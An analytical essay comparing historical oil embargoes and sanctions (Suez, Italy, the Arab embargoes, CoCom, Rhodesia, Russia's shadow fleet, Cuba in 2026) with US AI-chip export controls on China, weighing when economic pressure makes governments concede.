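In 1956 the United States used oil and money to pressure Britain. Egypt had nationalised the Suez Canal Company in July. Israel invaded Egypt on 29 October, and Britain and France attacked two days later. Britain accepted a cease-fire on 6 November and announced on 3 December that it would withdraw its troops.

The fighting had disrupted Europe's oil supply. Sunken ships blocked the canal, and saboteurs had destroyed three pumping stations on the pipeline from Iraq. On 7 November Saudi Arabia banned deliveries of its oil to Britain and France. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 303d Meeting of the National Security Council*, American officials heard the next day that Europe had about two weeks' supply of crude oil and four to six weeks' supply of refined products.

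The Americans had a plan to send Europe oil from Venezuela and the American Gulf coast. President Eisenhower decided not to consider using it until there was a cease-fire in Egypt and a United Nations force was operating there. His treasury secretary, George Humphrey, wanted to wait until the British and French had complied with the United Nations. Eisenhower also delayed because Arab governments might cut off all their oil if they thought he was rescuing the attackers, and the plan relied on 800,000 barrels a day from the Middle East.

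The financial pressure on Britain came from a run on the pound. *Was Suez in 1956 the First Financial Crisis of the Twenty-First Century?* (Boughton, 2001) describes how the Bank of England spent its dollars to keep the pound at $2.80. The Bank tried to hold at least $2 billion in reserve, because traders would take a smaller sum as a sign that Britain might devalue. Reserves had been falling slowly but fell much faster once the fighting began.

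Harold Macmillan, the chancellor of the exchequer, hoped for American money and a loan from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which would also need American support. Humphrey refused to help until Britain stopped defying the United Nations. Macmillan would have to announce on 4 December that the reserves had dropped below $2 billion. On 3 December the cabinet agreed to withdraw. Humphrey then proposed that Britain draw $561 million from the IMF immediately, with another $739 million available if needed.

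The sequence suggests that money mattered more than oil. Britain accepted the cease-fire on 6 November, so neither the Saudi ban nor Eisenhower's decision of 8 November can explain it. However, American officials had agreed on 4 November to take no initiative on emergency oil, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Executive Office Building, Washington, November 4, 1956*, so the British may have sensed their reluctance before the 8th. Washington started the oil plan on 30 November, after Britain had told the United Nations that a phased withdrawal would begin but before Britain announced its withdrawal. Washington held back the money until that announcement.

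Still, the oil and financial pressures are hard to separate completely. Britain had to pay for replacement oil from the Americas in dollars, which threatened to drain the reserves it was using to defend the pound.

### Cuba, 2026

Venezuela had been Cuba's main oil supplier, but shipments stopped in January 2026 after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump then threatened tariffs on countries that supplied oil to Cuba. Cuba had three nationwide blackouts in March, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's 'Maximum Pressure' Campaign on Cuba, Explained*, which also notes that the country's energy system had suffered from years of underinvestment. Washington made an exception allowing private Cuban firms to import fuel.

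By July Havana had electricity for only two hours a day, and the lack of fuel was disrupting transport, hospitals and refuse collection, according to EFE's *Asedio petrolero, sanciones y amenaza militar* (2026). In November more than 100,000 Cubans were waiting for surgery and 3.5 million faced water shortages, according to YAC News' *Cuba's hospitals ration care as U.S. widens sanctions* (2026), which also reports a warning from United Nations experts about collective punishment.

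American officials wanted Cuba to open up its economy and political system, and some suggested that President Miguel Díaz-Canel might have to leave office. Early in the year, Washington may have considered supplying oil if Cuba privatised its state oil company and removed Díaz-Canel, according to a Miami Herald report, based on one source, that Castillo (2026) relays in *Secret U.S.-Cuba Energy Deal Could Have Solved Crisis, But Was Thwarted*.

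By the end of June Cuba had approved a series of free-market reforms, but talks with Washington had stalled. Rodríguez (2026), in *Cuban official says talks with the US are at a standstill*, reports that the Cuban foreign minister claimed the reforms had never been part of the talks and complained that the United States had responded to the reforms with new sanctions. The minister had good reason to deny giving in to pressure, so the shortage may still have influenced the reforms.

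*Cuban FM blasts Rubio for 'chronically lying' about US fuel blockade* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV, reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio denied there was a blockade. That denial made it harder for Washington to promise Cuba that the oil would return if it complied. In November the United States was still widening its sanctions. The embargo had caused severe hardship without producing the political change Washington wanted.

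### How scholars count success

Spain and Britain changed course under embargo and Cuba did not, but these cases don't establish how often embargoes work. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott tried to answer that question for sanctions in general by scoring a large number of cases. They gave each case one mark from 1 to 4 for how far the government imposing the sanctions got what it wanted, and another for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two marks and counted 9 or more as a success, so a case needed at least 3 on both.

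Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott (1990) found 40 successes in 115 cases of economic sanctions from 1914 to 1990, or about 35%. Pape (1997) reexamined the 40 in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* and accepted only 5, which would reduce the rate to about 4%.

| Pape's verdict on the 40 successes | Cases |
|---|---|
| Direct or indirect force settled the dispute | 18 |
| No evidence that the target made the concession | 8 |
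| Not a case of economic sanctions | 6 |
| Impossible to tell | 3 |
| Success for sanctions | 5 |

Pape wanted to know what sanctions could achieve on their own. Under the original scoring, a case could count as a success even if military force had contributed much to the outcome, as long as sanctions had also contributed substantially. This is also reasonable to measure, since governments often use sanctions and military threats together. The two are not always easy to separate. The Royal Navy, for example, enforced the oil embargo on Spain.

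Both counts also leave out threats that worked. A government that expects an embargo to hurt may give in before it starts, so the case never appears in a list of embargoes. Suppose a country threatens 100 governments with embargoes, and 40 give in immediately. It embargoes the other 60, and 6 of those give in. Its embargoes succeed 10% of the time, but it gets its way in 46 of the 100 disputes.

In December 1943, Franco told the German ambassador that Spain needed gasoline and cotton, which only the Americans could supply. The Allies had not issued an ultimatum over the Spanish volunteers in Russia, but he expected one, so he had asked Germany to let him withdraw them. He may have exaggerated the pressure to excuse himself to the Germans. If he was truthful, though, the prospect of another embargo led him to seek the withdrawal, which months of reduced supplies had not done.

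Neither success rate is much use for predicting what chip controls will do. Pape counts only attempts to make a government change its political behaviour. He classes the denial of critical goods to delay a rival's military progress separately, as a "strategic embargo", and the American chip controls fit that description better.

### When governments gave way

These cases suggest that a target is more likely to concede when the sender asks for something limited, controls nearly all the supply, can check whether the target has complied, and restores the supply once it has.

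| Case | Demand | Control of supply | Ability to check | Relief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 1940 | Stay neutral, don't re-export oil | Nearly complete | Good | Oil ration | Agreement in six weeks |
| Spain, 1941–42 | Records and inspectors, plus wider political changes | Nearly complete | Good for oil, poor for the rest | Larger ration | Records and inspectors only |
| Spain, 1944 | End tungsten sales, expel German agents | Nearly complete, but senders divided | Poor | Ration restored | Partial |
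| Britain, 1956 | Withdraw from Egypt | American approval decisive for the loan | Good | Loan and emergency oil | Withdrawal |
| Cuba, 2026 | Change the economic and political system | Extensive | Mixed | No settled terms | Some reforms, no settlement |

The size of the demand matters because leaders who concede have to face the political consequences. Franco could stay neutral and keep power, and the British government could withdraw from Egypt without losing office. Cuba's leaders may have believed that conceding to Washington would end their rule. *Political dynamics of economic sanctions*, a study of the Arab oil embargoes of 1956, 1967 and 1973, also concludes that success depends partly on how the governments imposing sanctions present their demands and how far they can negotiate over them.

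Spain's compliance was easiest to check when the demands concerned oil itself. One company distributed nearly all the oil in mainland Spain, from 54 installations, so inspectors could compare what arrived with what Spain used. They had no similar way to track German spies or smuggled tungsten.

A target also finds it easier to trust a sender that restores supply quickly. Spain received about 15,600 tons of oil in September 1940 and 52,000 in October. After the 1944 settlement, almost 66,000 tons arrived in May.

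The cases are few, and it is easy to find conditions that fit once the outcomes are known. Several of these conditions also changed together. The 1944 embargo, for example, combined a costly demand, poor monitoring and a quarrel between the governments imposing it, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

### What China could do to have the chip controls lifted

The United States has never given China a list of steps that would end the chip controls. It came closest in December 2024, when the Commerce Department announced two objectives: to slow China's development of advanced AI that could change warfare, and to hold back its domestic chip industry. China is unlikely to abandon its chip industry on request, but it could in theory promise to keep American chips out of weapons programmes. To check that promise, American inspectors would need to know what the chips were calculating and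 for whom, which they could not learn by counting chips.

Britain and the United States could withhold aviation gasoline from Spain while supplying fuel for trucks and fishing boats. The chip rules also separate products, but mainly by performance, and the same powerful chip can help design a weapon or run an online shop.

Another difficulty is that some supporters of the controls want China to stay a generation or more behind. That is a much larger demand than asking it to stop doing something. No government in the cases above accepted permanent weakness to get its supplies back.

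The United States also has less control over China's supply of AI chips than it and Britain had over Spain's oil. China makes some of these chips itself, and the United States needs help from the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to restrict the rest. These governments and their companies have interests in the Chinese market, much as Britain had its own reasons for wanting a deal with Franco.

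Beijing also cannot be confident that a concession would bring lasting relief. Washington reversed its ban on the H20 within three months in 2025 and later approved the more powerful H200. In April 2026 a House committee advanced several bills on export controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a comment by the British foreign policy institute, argues that inconsistent American policy makes planning difficult for allies. The inconsistency must also make American promises less credible to China, since a later president or Congress could reverse them.

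A narrower bargain might be possible, in which China allows inspections at particular data centres in exchange for a fixed number of chips, much as Spain accepted inspectors in exchange for oil. Inspectors could at least confirm that the chips were still there. But China would have to let Americans into important facilities, and the United States would have to accept that China was gaining some computing power. The arrangement might make more sense as a safety measure than as a way to end the controls altogether.

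Without any terms for ending the controls, China has little reason to change its policies in the hope of getting chips, and strong reason to spend money on making its own.

### What the United States has gained from chip sales

The clearest case of Washington using chips as leverage came in 2025. That April, during the trade dispute, China restricted exports of rare-earth magnets, which carmakers and weapons manufacturers need. In July Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to allow sales of H20 chips to an agreement on restoring those exports. If the chips helped to secure that agreement, the United States gained something from them, but it was mostly recovering what it had recently lost.

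Under the published terms for H200 sales, Washington asks even less of the Chinese government. It takes a share of the proceeds and chooses the customers, but it doesn't require Beijing to change its military, human rights or AI policies. There is no clear public evidence that Beijing made a policy concession in return. Its decision to keep most of the chips out suggests that it did not value them enough to concede much for them, at least on the terms available. It might concede more for Nvidia's newest chips, which Washington has more reason to withhold.

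Chips are also harder to bargain with than oil because they last. Spain burned its oil and needed another delivery the next month, so Britain and the United States could keep checking its behaviour and threatening to stop deliveries. Once a chip has reached a Chinese data centre, the United States can threaten only to withhold later shipments, repairs or software. Rented computing time would be closer to the Spanish arrangement because it can be cut off.

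## What happens when other suppliers stay in the market

Britain and the United States could ration Spain's oil because nobody else could deliver any. In most other oil embargoes, another producer has had oil to sell, so the target has paid more for a while and then carried on much as before.

### Italy, 1935–36

Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935, and the League of Nations imposed sanctions the following month. League members stopped selling Italy arms, lending it money and buying its goods, but they kept selling it oil.

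League members discussed an embargo on oil, coal, iron and steel in early November but put off the decision. Ristuccia's *1935 Sanctions Against Italy* summarizes a February 1936 report by a committee of experts on what an oil embargo could achieve. The committee found that if every country took part, the embargo would take three to three and a half months to become fully effective. If only League members took part, it would still work as long as the United States, which had never joined the League, limited its exports to Italy to their normal pre-1935 level. Without that limit, the embargo would only make oil harder and more expensive for Italy to buy.

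In the year to June 1935, American companies provided most of Italy's imported lubricants, but never more than 19% of its imported fuel oil or 12% of its imported petrol in any month. The League still needed Washington's help because Italy was a small customer by American producers' standards, and they could have replaced all its other suppliers.

The League was also running out of time. An embargo that began on 12 February, the day the experts finished, would not have taken full effect until mid-May, and Italian troops entered the Ethiopian capital on 5 May. The experts estimated that Italy had at least 700,000 tons of oil in stock and that the war was using 20,000 to 30,000 tons a month, so the army could have fought on for nearly two years if civilians had gone without. Mussolini reportedly told Hitler in 1938 that sanctions on such materials would have forced him out of Ethiopia within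 a week, which is hard to believe given these figures.

Ristuccia tried to work out what an embargo on crude oil would have done to Italian industry. He estimated from monthly data for 1930 to 1935 how Italy's demand for crude moved with industrial output, wages and prices, then projected that demand into early 1936. Washington could have called two different amounts of American sales to Italy normal: 11,415 tons a month, as much as in the best month since 1929, or about 2,000 tons, the monthly average for 1930–35. If American companies had sold the higher amount, industrial output would have fallen by 28% between March and June, or hardly at all if the Italian government had also doubled the price of oil relative to wages. If they had sold the lower amount, output would have dropped by 80%.

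The percentages deserve little weight. Ristuccia's model covers only crude oil, of which Italy imported 220,000 tons in 1935. Later in the decade, Italian industry and transport used about 3.6 million tons of fuel oil and similar products a year, so an embargo that included refined fuels might have hurt Italy much more. The monthly projections are also erratic, with demand falling from 31,656 tons in May 1936 to none in June. The conclusion that the outcome depended on the United States is sounder, because the League's experts had reached it by other means.

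Oil prices in Italy rose even though the League never imposed an oil embargo. The official wholesale index for oil products rose 41%, from 85.1 in June 1935 to 120.3 in November. New fuel taxes and a state import monopoly explain some of this, but the government introduced them in October, and the index had already risen 21% by September. When prices are high, any seller who stays while others leave can profit. Felice Guarneri, who ran Italy's foreign trade, recalled in his memoirs that all the large oil companies operating in Italy had promised to keep delivering on normal payment terms even if the League imposed an embargo. Ristuccia doubts the claim about normal terms, given how prices were rising.

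The League would have had the same difficulty with coal. Germany was outside the League and sold Italy 4.7 million tons between November 1935 and June 1936, more than two-fifths of what Ristuccia estimates Italy needed. With those deliveries, output from its own mines and the coal its railways had in stock, Italy would have been about a fifth short, and it could have covered most of the shortfall by heating fewer buildings and stopping construction.

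### The Arab embargoes of 1967 and 1973

During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, several Arab states stopped selling oil to the United States, Britain and West Germany. The United States and Britain made up the loss by importing from other countries, according to the Strauss Center's *Oil as a Weapon*. Oil from one country can generally replace oil from another, so a ban aimed at particular buyers mostly changes where each country's oil is shipped.

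Suppose the world ships 100 cargoes of oil a month, 40 of them from Arab exporters, and the Netherlands needs 5. If the Arab exporters refuse to sell to the Netherlands, an oil company can send it 5 cargoes from Iran or Nigeria and send Arab oil to the customers who were expecting those cargoes. Some voyages get longer, but every customer still gets its oil. If the Arab exporters also cut production by 10 cargoes a month, only 90 remain, and the companies can only decide which customers go short.

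In 1973, the Arab governments embargoed the United States and the Netherlands. Most of them also cut their total exports and planned further cuts of 5% a month until Israel met their demands. *The Power of Oil* (Licklider, 1988) explains that the cuts were meant to stop embargoed countries from buying oil through other importers. The apparent shortage helped OPEC's Arab and non-Arab members quadruple the price of oil.

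By late November the oil companies were quietly sharing out the oil they had, and the Dutch were no shorter of oil than their neighbours. Other governments gave the Dutch little help. Britain refused to send them any oil and opposed the companies' efforts to spread the shortage evenly. The other members of the European Community agreed to share only after the Dutch threatened to stop exporting natural gas.

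Production cuts hurt because rerouting shipments can't replace oil that nobody has pumped. They also hurt countries the exporters were trying to befriend. But the exporters could easily afford the cuts, because a country that sold a quarter less oil at four times the price took in three times as much money.

Licklider studied how five governments responded.

| Country | How Arab exporters treated it | Change in its policy on the Arab–Israeli conflict |
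|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Embargo | Signed a European statement close to a UN resolution it had backed in 1972; offered nothing more when the embargo continued |
| Britain | "Friendly", with full supply promised | Kept its existing policy, which already leaned towards the Arab states |
| Canada | Embargo at first, then the general cuts | Abstained on a UN resolution on Palestinian rights that it had opposed a year earlier |
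| Japan | General cuts, then "friendly" from 25 December | Called for Israel to leave all the occupied territory; promised aid to Arab countries |
| United States | Embargo | Rearmed Israel, then pressed it to make limited withdrawals |

Japan looked like the easiest target, since imported oil had supplied 71% of its energy in 1970. Arab governments apparently asked it to break diplomatic relations with Israel, end trade with it, give the Arab side military help and pressure Washington. Japan met none of these demands, and much of the promised aid seems never to have arrived, but the exporters still reclassified Japan as friendly. Canada, which needed Middle Eastern oil least, moved quickly.

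Licklider concludes that none of the five countries changed its policy significantly, because the shortage did not coerce top leaders or put them under much political pressure at home. By contrast, the political scientist Klaus Knorr counted the episode among four examples of successful economic coercion, although he doubted that the embargo itself had much effect. The Europeans and Japanese did issue the kind of statements that Arab governments wanted. The American case is the hardest to judge, because Henry Kissinger was already working on a cease-fire when the embargo began, and the war alone might have persuaded him to spend the next two years on Middle Eastern diplomacy.

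Licklider suggests that the 1967 embargo may have affected Britain more, even though it was short and Britain found other oil. Five months later Britain devalued the pound, which led it to withdraw its forces from east of Suez. But the war had also closed the Suez Canal, and Prime Minister Harold Wilson put the cost of the closure at £56 million a month. The Arab governments also had not imposed the embargo to get Britain out of Asia.

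### How few firms make advanced chips

The Netherlands responded to the 1973 embargo by getting oil from other countries, but China can't respond to chip controls the same way. Most stages of chip production depend on one to three companies, nearly all of them in the United States or in countries that rely on it for their security.

| Stage | Leading suppliers outside China | Governments that must cooperate |
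|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | Nvidia, AMD | United States |
| Chip design software | Cadence, Synopsys | United States |
| Manufacturing | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Lithography machines | ASML, the only seller of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) models | Netherlands |
| Other factory tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |

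The stages of chipmaking also depend on one another, unlike oilfields. Suppose ten countries could each supply all the oil a target needs, and each has a 90% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the embargo holds only 35% of the time, because one willing seller is enough to break it. Suppose instead that a chip factory needs five imported inputs, and the embargoing countries have an independent 70% chance of cutting off each one. The factory gets all five less than 1% of the time.

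An oil embargo fails if any large producer stays in the market, but controls on chipmaking can succeed even if several of them fail, provided one essential input stays out of reach. This difference holds even though governments influence one another's decisions and a factory may be able to get by with older equipment.

This advantage applies only against a target that wants to make its own chips. A finished processor already contains the work of every stage, so a buyer needs only one willing seller, as with oil. In that respect, a ban on selling Nvidia chips to China resembles the selective embargo of 1967. Controls on lithography machines are closer to the production cuts of 1973, because they limit the number of chips available for China to buy.

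The law makes chips harder to reroute than oil. Oil companies redirected their tankers openly in 1973, and no Arab government could punish them except by withholding more oil. But American export rules still apply to an Nvidia chip after its first sale, so a dealer abroad who sends it on to China without a licence breaks American law.

The Foreign Direct Product Rule extends the controls to chips made abroad, because almost every chip factory in the world uses some American tools or design software. The League had no such power over American oil companies in 1936. But the companies Washington can threaten this way are based in allied countries, whose governments object.

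### CoCom, 1949–94

CoCom, the Cold War committee on technology exports, falls between the cases of oil and chips. A small group of friendly countries controlled the most advanced goods, as with chips, but each had companies that wanted to sell, as with oil.

The members of CoCom, the Western committee on export controls, were the United States, Japan and most of NATO, and Australia joined near the end. Their officials met in Paris and agreed on lists of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc, including computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machinery. No treaty bound them, and a member could ask for permission to sell a listed item. In the 1970s, when relations with Moscow were improving, members received thousands of these exceptions a year. The United States asked for them too. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell machines for making precision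 ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles.

In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state company, sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines. Soviet shipyards used them to make quieter propellers for submarines, which NATO then found harder to track. *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, by Galeev and Sastry, reports that Norwegian officials had recorded their share of the goods as spare parts for a civilian plant, and Japanese officials had recorded theirs as older models that the rules allowed. Toshiba had at first turned the Soviet buyers away, but changed its mind when it learned that French firms were selling them similar equipment.

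Lind and Mastanduno draw three discouraging lessons from CoCom in *Hard Then, Harder Now*. One is that control lists grow. Military power depends on civilian technology, so officials can always find another product that matters. They also use export controls to punish a rival for something else, and politicians gain by looking tough. In the 1980s the Pentagon insisted on restricting personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. With each addition, more firms lose sales and allied governments become less willing to enforce the rest. The American chip rules have already grown this way, from processors and factory equipment in 2022 to memory and more software in 2024.

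Determined buyers also find ways to get restricted goods. The Pentagon used documents from a Soviet defector to calculate that Soviet theft and smuggling had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later.

Controls also set allies against each other. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in 1981, the United States extended its sanctions on the Soviet Union to European companies, partly because it objected to a pipeline that Europeans were helping to build. European governments told their companies to ignore the sanctions and honour their contracts. Margaret Thatcher, usually a close ally of Washington, complained that Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend."

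Galeev and Sastry describe many of the same failures and still conclude that "for all intents and purposes, it worked." The Soviet Union never caught up in computing. Even by the Pentagon's figures, it was still four to six years behind after a decade of large-scale theft. Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Defense Department's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Pentagon later calculated a much larger lead in microelectronics for the same decade, so these estimates must be rough. Both also came from officials with an interest in strict controls.

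The two accounts disagree mainly about what counts as success. Lind and Mastanduno stress that the Soviet Union remained a dangerous military rival for four decades despite the lag. CoCom looks more successful if the aim was delay, as it mostly is with chips, but it is hard to tell how much of the delay CoCom caused. Soviet factory managers had quotas to meet and little reason to risk new methods. A truck plant, the state tourism agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee could all be trying to get the same IBM computer at once. Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviet economy held the country back more than CoCom did, and both accounts describe China as far better placed to use the technology it gets. Similar controls would therefore probably delay China less today.

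### Why allies are harder to keep together now

The Soviet bloc accounted for at most 10% of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Supplier countries also differ more in how much they fear China than CoCom members did in how much they feared the Soviet Union. Japan has a territorial dispute with China, while the Netherlands is far away and faces no direct threat. South Korea and Taiwan worry about being drawn into a war between China and the United States.

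CoCom's decisions applied to every member at the same time. Washington now negotiates with one government after another. Lind and Mastanduno report that Chinese companies stockpiled older lithography machines after the United States had announced its controls but before its partners announced theirs. To keep its partners' support, the Biden administration also let TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying restricted equipment, below the most advanced level, to their own factories in China.

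The Netherlands matters most because of ASML. The company has never shipped an EUV machine to China, and the Dutch government has restricted exports of some of its older deep ultraviolet (DUV) models since 2023. The current dispute is over selling the remaining DUV models and repairing the DUV machines already in Chinese factories. Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, describes the MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026 that would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced tools. If they refused, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls directly to their companies.

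China provided almost a third of ASML's revenue in 2025. The proposed MATCH Act could put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the restrictions would only make Chinese competitors build their own tools faster, though the threat to ASML's sales gives him reason to say so whether or not it is true.

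The Dutch government objects more to the method than to the controls themselves. Its foreign ministry called measures that reach beyond a country's borders "unacceptable between partners." People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) reports that by early December the prime minister, Rob Jetten, had called the bill "extremely unwise" and the EU's trade commissioner had expressed serious concerns. The outlet belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, which has a motive to publicise a quarrel among Western allies, but the Dutch had already made the same complaint to the Western press.

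Washington would probably win a direct confrontation, because ASML can't easily make its machines without American parts. But using that power gives foreign companies a reason to avoid American parts. When the United States restricted satellite exports, foreign manufacturers began designing American components out of their products, and the American share of the world market fell from 63% in 1998 to 41% in 2005. If ASML or Tokyo Electron did the same, Washington would gradually lose its legal basis for controlling their sales.

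South Korea could become a similar problem. Its memory makers have followed the American rules, but Lind and Mastanduno note that Seoul has passed no export controls of its own, so compliance depends on the companies' fear of Washington. The chairman of SK Hynix has warned that the company could not recover if it gave up the Chinese market.

### Nvidia and the split in Washington

An embargo also lasts only if those imposing it want to keep it going. The Arab exporters of 1973 made more money by selling less oil, but American chip companies lose money when they can't sell to China, so they have a strong incentive to fight the controls.

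Nvidia opposed the diffusion rule of January 2025 and lobbied hard for permission to sell the H200. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, argued that selling China weaker chips would keep it dependent on the United States and discourage it from developing its own. Caputo and Curi (2026) report in *Scoop* that he largely persuaded President Trump and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

The argument served Nvidia's interests, but it isn't absurd. The oil companies kept supplying their Italian customers in 1935 for much the same reason, expecting other sellers to take the business if they left. But Beijing kept most H200 chips out precisely because it did not want to be dependent. Washington can hardly keep China dependent on chips that China declines to buy, so the H200 case counts against the argument.

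Officials also disagreed about enforcing the existing rules. Citing six unnamed officials, Caputo and Curi report that in May, August and November 2026 Trump approved action against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. They write that Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, resisted or delayed each time. In the November meeting, Lutnick reportedly warned that a crackdown would start a trade war. The Commerce Department denied that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had confronted Lutnick over the issue.

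Public evidence supports the broader picture. Curi and Caputo's other *Scoop* (2026), published the same day, reports, based on official notices, that the Commerce Department had added nothing to its Entity List for over a year. On 13 November, Bessent said publicly that the Treasury, State and Defense departments had wanted for months to list Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under scrutiny over possible chip diversion (Associated Press, *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports*, 2026). Megaspeed says it complies with American export rules.

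Three days later the Commerce Department published the new rule on overseas data centres and said that the Treasury and the White House's National Security Council had written it and ordered its release. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Trump said one of the two camps wanted to be friendly with China and the other wanted "a blowup". He called both views acceptable and said he had no plans to replace Lutnick.

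Trump's summary exaggerates the distance between them. Bessent said of the existing controls, "We just need them enforced" (Stanciuc, *Bessent on AI chip curbs*, 2026). On 20 November he said that no further limits were needed on selling older Nvidia chips to China (Associated Press, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). The Treasury wanted to stop illegal and indirect supply but was not asking to end the licensed sales.

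Nvidia's influence may have weakened. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that policy was moving towards tighter controls. Congress is also pushing for them. Lutnick agreed to testify to the Senate Banking Committee about chip exports, backed out, and then agreed again after the committee's Republican chairman threatened to compel him, according to *US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Testify on Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Trump could still reverse course, as he did on the H20 in 2025.

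### Are chips a stronger chokepoint than oil?

A country that wants to manufacture the most advanced chips needs EUV lithography machines, which only ASML sells. No oil exporter has ever had that position. Italy could have turned to American oil companies in 1936, and the Dutch could burn Iranian or Nigerian oil in 1973. Another oil exporter can supply a new buyer by redirecting its tankers, but a new lithography company would need years of research and a network of specialised suppliers.

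The advantage of chip controls over oil embargoes is less clear in the cases of Spain in 1940 and Japan in 1941. The United States and its partners controlled almost all the oil that either country could reach, so oil was as tight a chokepoint as any part of the chip supply chain is now. Cutting it off also took effect faster, because both countries were burning through their stocks.

The chip chokepoint weakens as the goods get closer to the user. Denying EUV machines requires the consent of one friendly government, which has already given it. Restricting DUV machines and repairs requires overriding that government's objections and getting Japan's help. Finished processors pass through distributors, server makers and data centres in dozens of countries, some of which have little interest in helping Washington.

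The United States is the least reliable part of the arrangement. The League worried that American companies would supply Italy with oil while others held back. The company best able to supply China with chips is also American, and it needs only its own government's permission, which it already has for the H200. Washington also dropped the diffusion rule in May 2025 and didn't replace it until November 2026. During those roughly 18 months, Reuters reports, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies were using.

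## Smuggling and supply through third countries

Even when every major supplier has agreed to an embargo, the embargoed good can reach the target through a neighbouring country or a company that hides the buyer. Oil reached Rhodesia by both routes during Britain's embargo, and an official inquiry later documented how.

### Rhodesia, 1965–79

Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, was a British colony in which about 220,000 white people ruled some 4 million black people. On 11 November 1965 its prime minister, Ian Smith, declared independence to avoid majority rule. Britain banned oil exports to the colony on 17 December. In January 1966 the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, told other Commonwealth leaders that sanctions might end the rebellion in "weeks rather than months", but Smith stayed in office until 1979.

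Rhodesia had no oilfields and no coast. Its only refinery got crude through a pipeline from Beira, a port in Mozambique, which Portugal then ruled. The Royal Navy began watching Beira in March 1966, and in April the United Nations Security Council authorised Britain to stop tankers bringing oil there for Rhodesia, by force if necessary. The patrol lasted until Mozambique became independent in 1975. It kept crude out of the pipeline, but Rhodesia closed its refinery and bought petrol and diesel refined in other countries.

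The fuel came by rail from Lourenço Marques, a port further south that the navy had no authority to blockade, and by road and rail from South Africa. Portugal and South Africa refused to enforce the embargo. South Africa also ordered the local subsidiaries of foreign oil companies to keep supplying Rhodesia, and threatened Britain with sanctions of its own. Rhodesians never ran out of fuel, though they paid more for it and had to ration petrol until 1971.

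In 1977 the British foreign secretary, David Owen, asked the barrister Thomas Bingham to find out how oil was reaching Rhodesia despite the embargo. Bingham's report, published the next year, found that companies belonging to Shell and BP had supplied Rhodesia through South African middlemen, at a time when the British government owned about half of BP.

The report also described a swap that began in 1968, after British officials learned that a British-registered company had been involved in the trade. The French company Total took over the deliveries to Rhodesia, and Shell and BP gave Total the same amount of oil in South Africa. Ministers could then say that no British company was supplying Rhodesia, even though it received as much fuel as before. Oil executives explained the arrangement to a cabinet minister, George Thomson, though Wilson later denied knowing about it. The swap ended in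 1971, and Shell and BP went back to supplying Rhodesia through their own subsidiary. British prosecutors brought no charges.

Stopping the supply would have meant confronting South Africa, where British companies had large investments. Britain may never have intended to do so. African governments wanted Britain to send troops, and the Organisation of African Unity had told its members to break relations with Britain if it had not put down the rebellion by 15 December 1965. Several did so, and Britain announced the oil embargo two days after the deadline. The embargo may instead have been meant to hold the Commonwealth together and head off demands for force against Rhodesia or sanctions against South Africa.

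Wilson probably believed in the embargo at first and later found it useful even though it was failing. He would hardly have predicted success within weeks, in front of the leaders he most needed to satisfy, if he had thought it was only for show. But the timing is consistent with the embargo being for show, and so is the navy's long stay at Beira after everybody knew that the oil was arriving by other routes.

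South Africa ended up with the leverage over Rhodesia that Britain had wanted. In 1976 it held back fuel and arms to press for a settlement, and that September Ian Smith, Rhodesia's prime minister, accepted majority rule in principle. By then he was also fighting a growing guerrilla war, so the shortage was only one of the pressures on him.

### Russia's shadow fleet

The embargo on buying Russian oil, in place since 2022, provides unusually good evidence about enforcement because officials and researchers have tracked the trade ship by ship.

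The European Union stopped buying most Russian seaborne crude in December 2022. Western governments still wanted to keep Russian oil on the world market, since removing it would have raised prices for their own voters, so they set a price cap. Western companies could ship or insure Russian crude for buyers elsewhere only if the buyer paid no more than $60 a barrel. The cap relied on a chokepoint, tanker insurance, which came mostly from Western firms. The EU and Britain lowered the limit to $47.60 in September 2025.

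Russia got around Western restrictions on its oil by using a "shadow fleet" of tankers. Traders bought old ships, often through companies whose real owners are hard to identify, and ran them without Western insurance. Western governments have responded by sanctioning individual tankers, so that any port or company dealing with them risks punishment.

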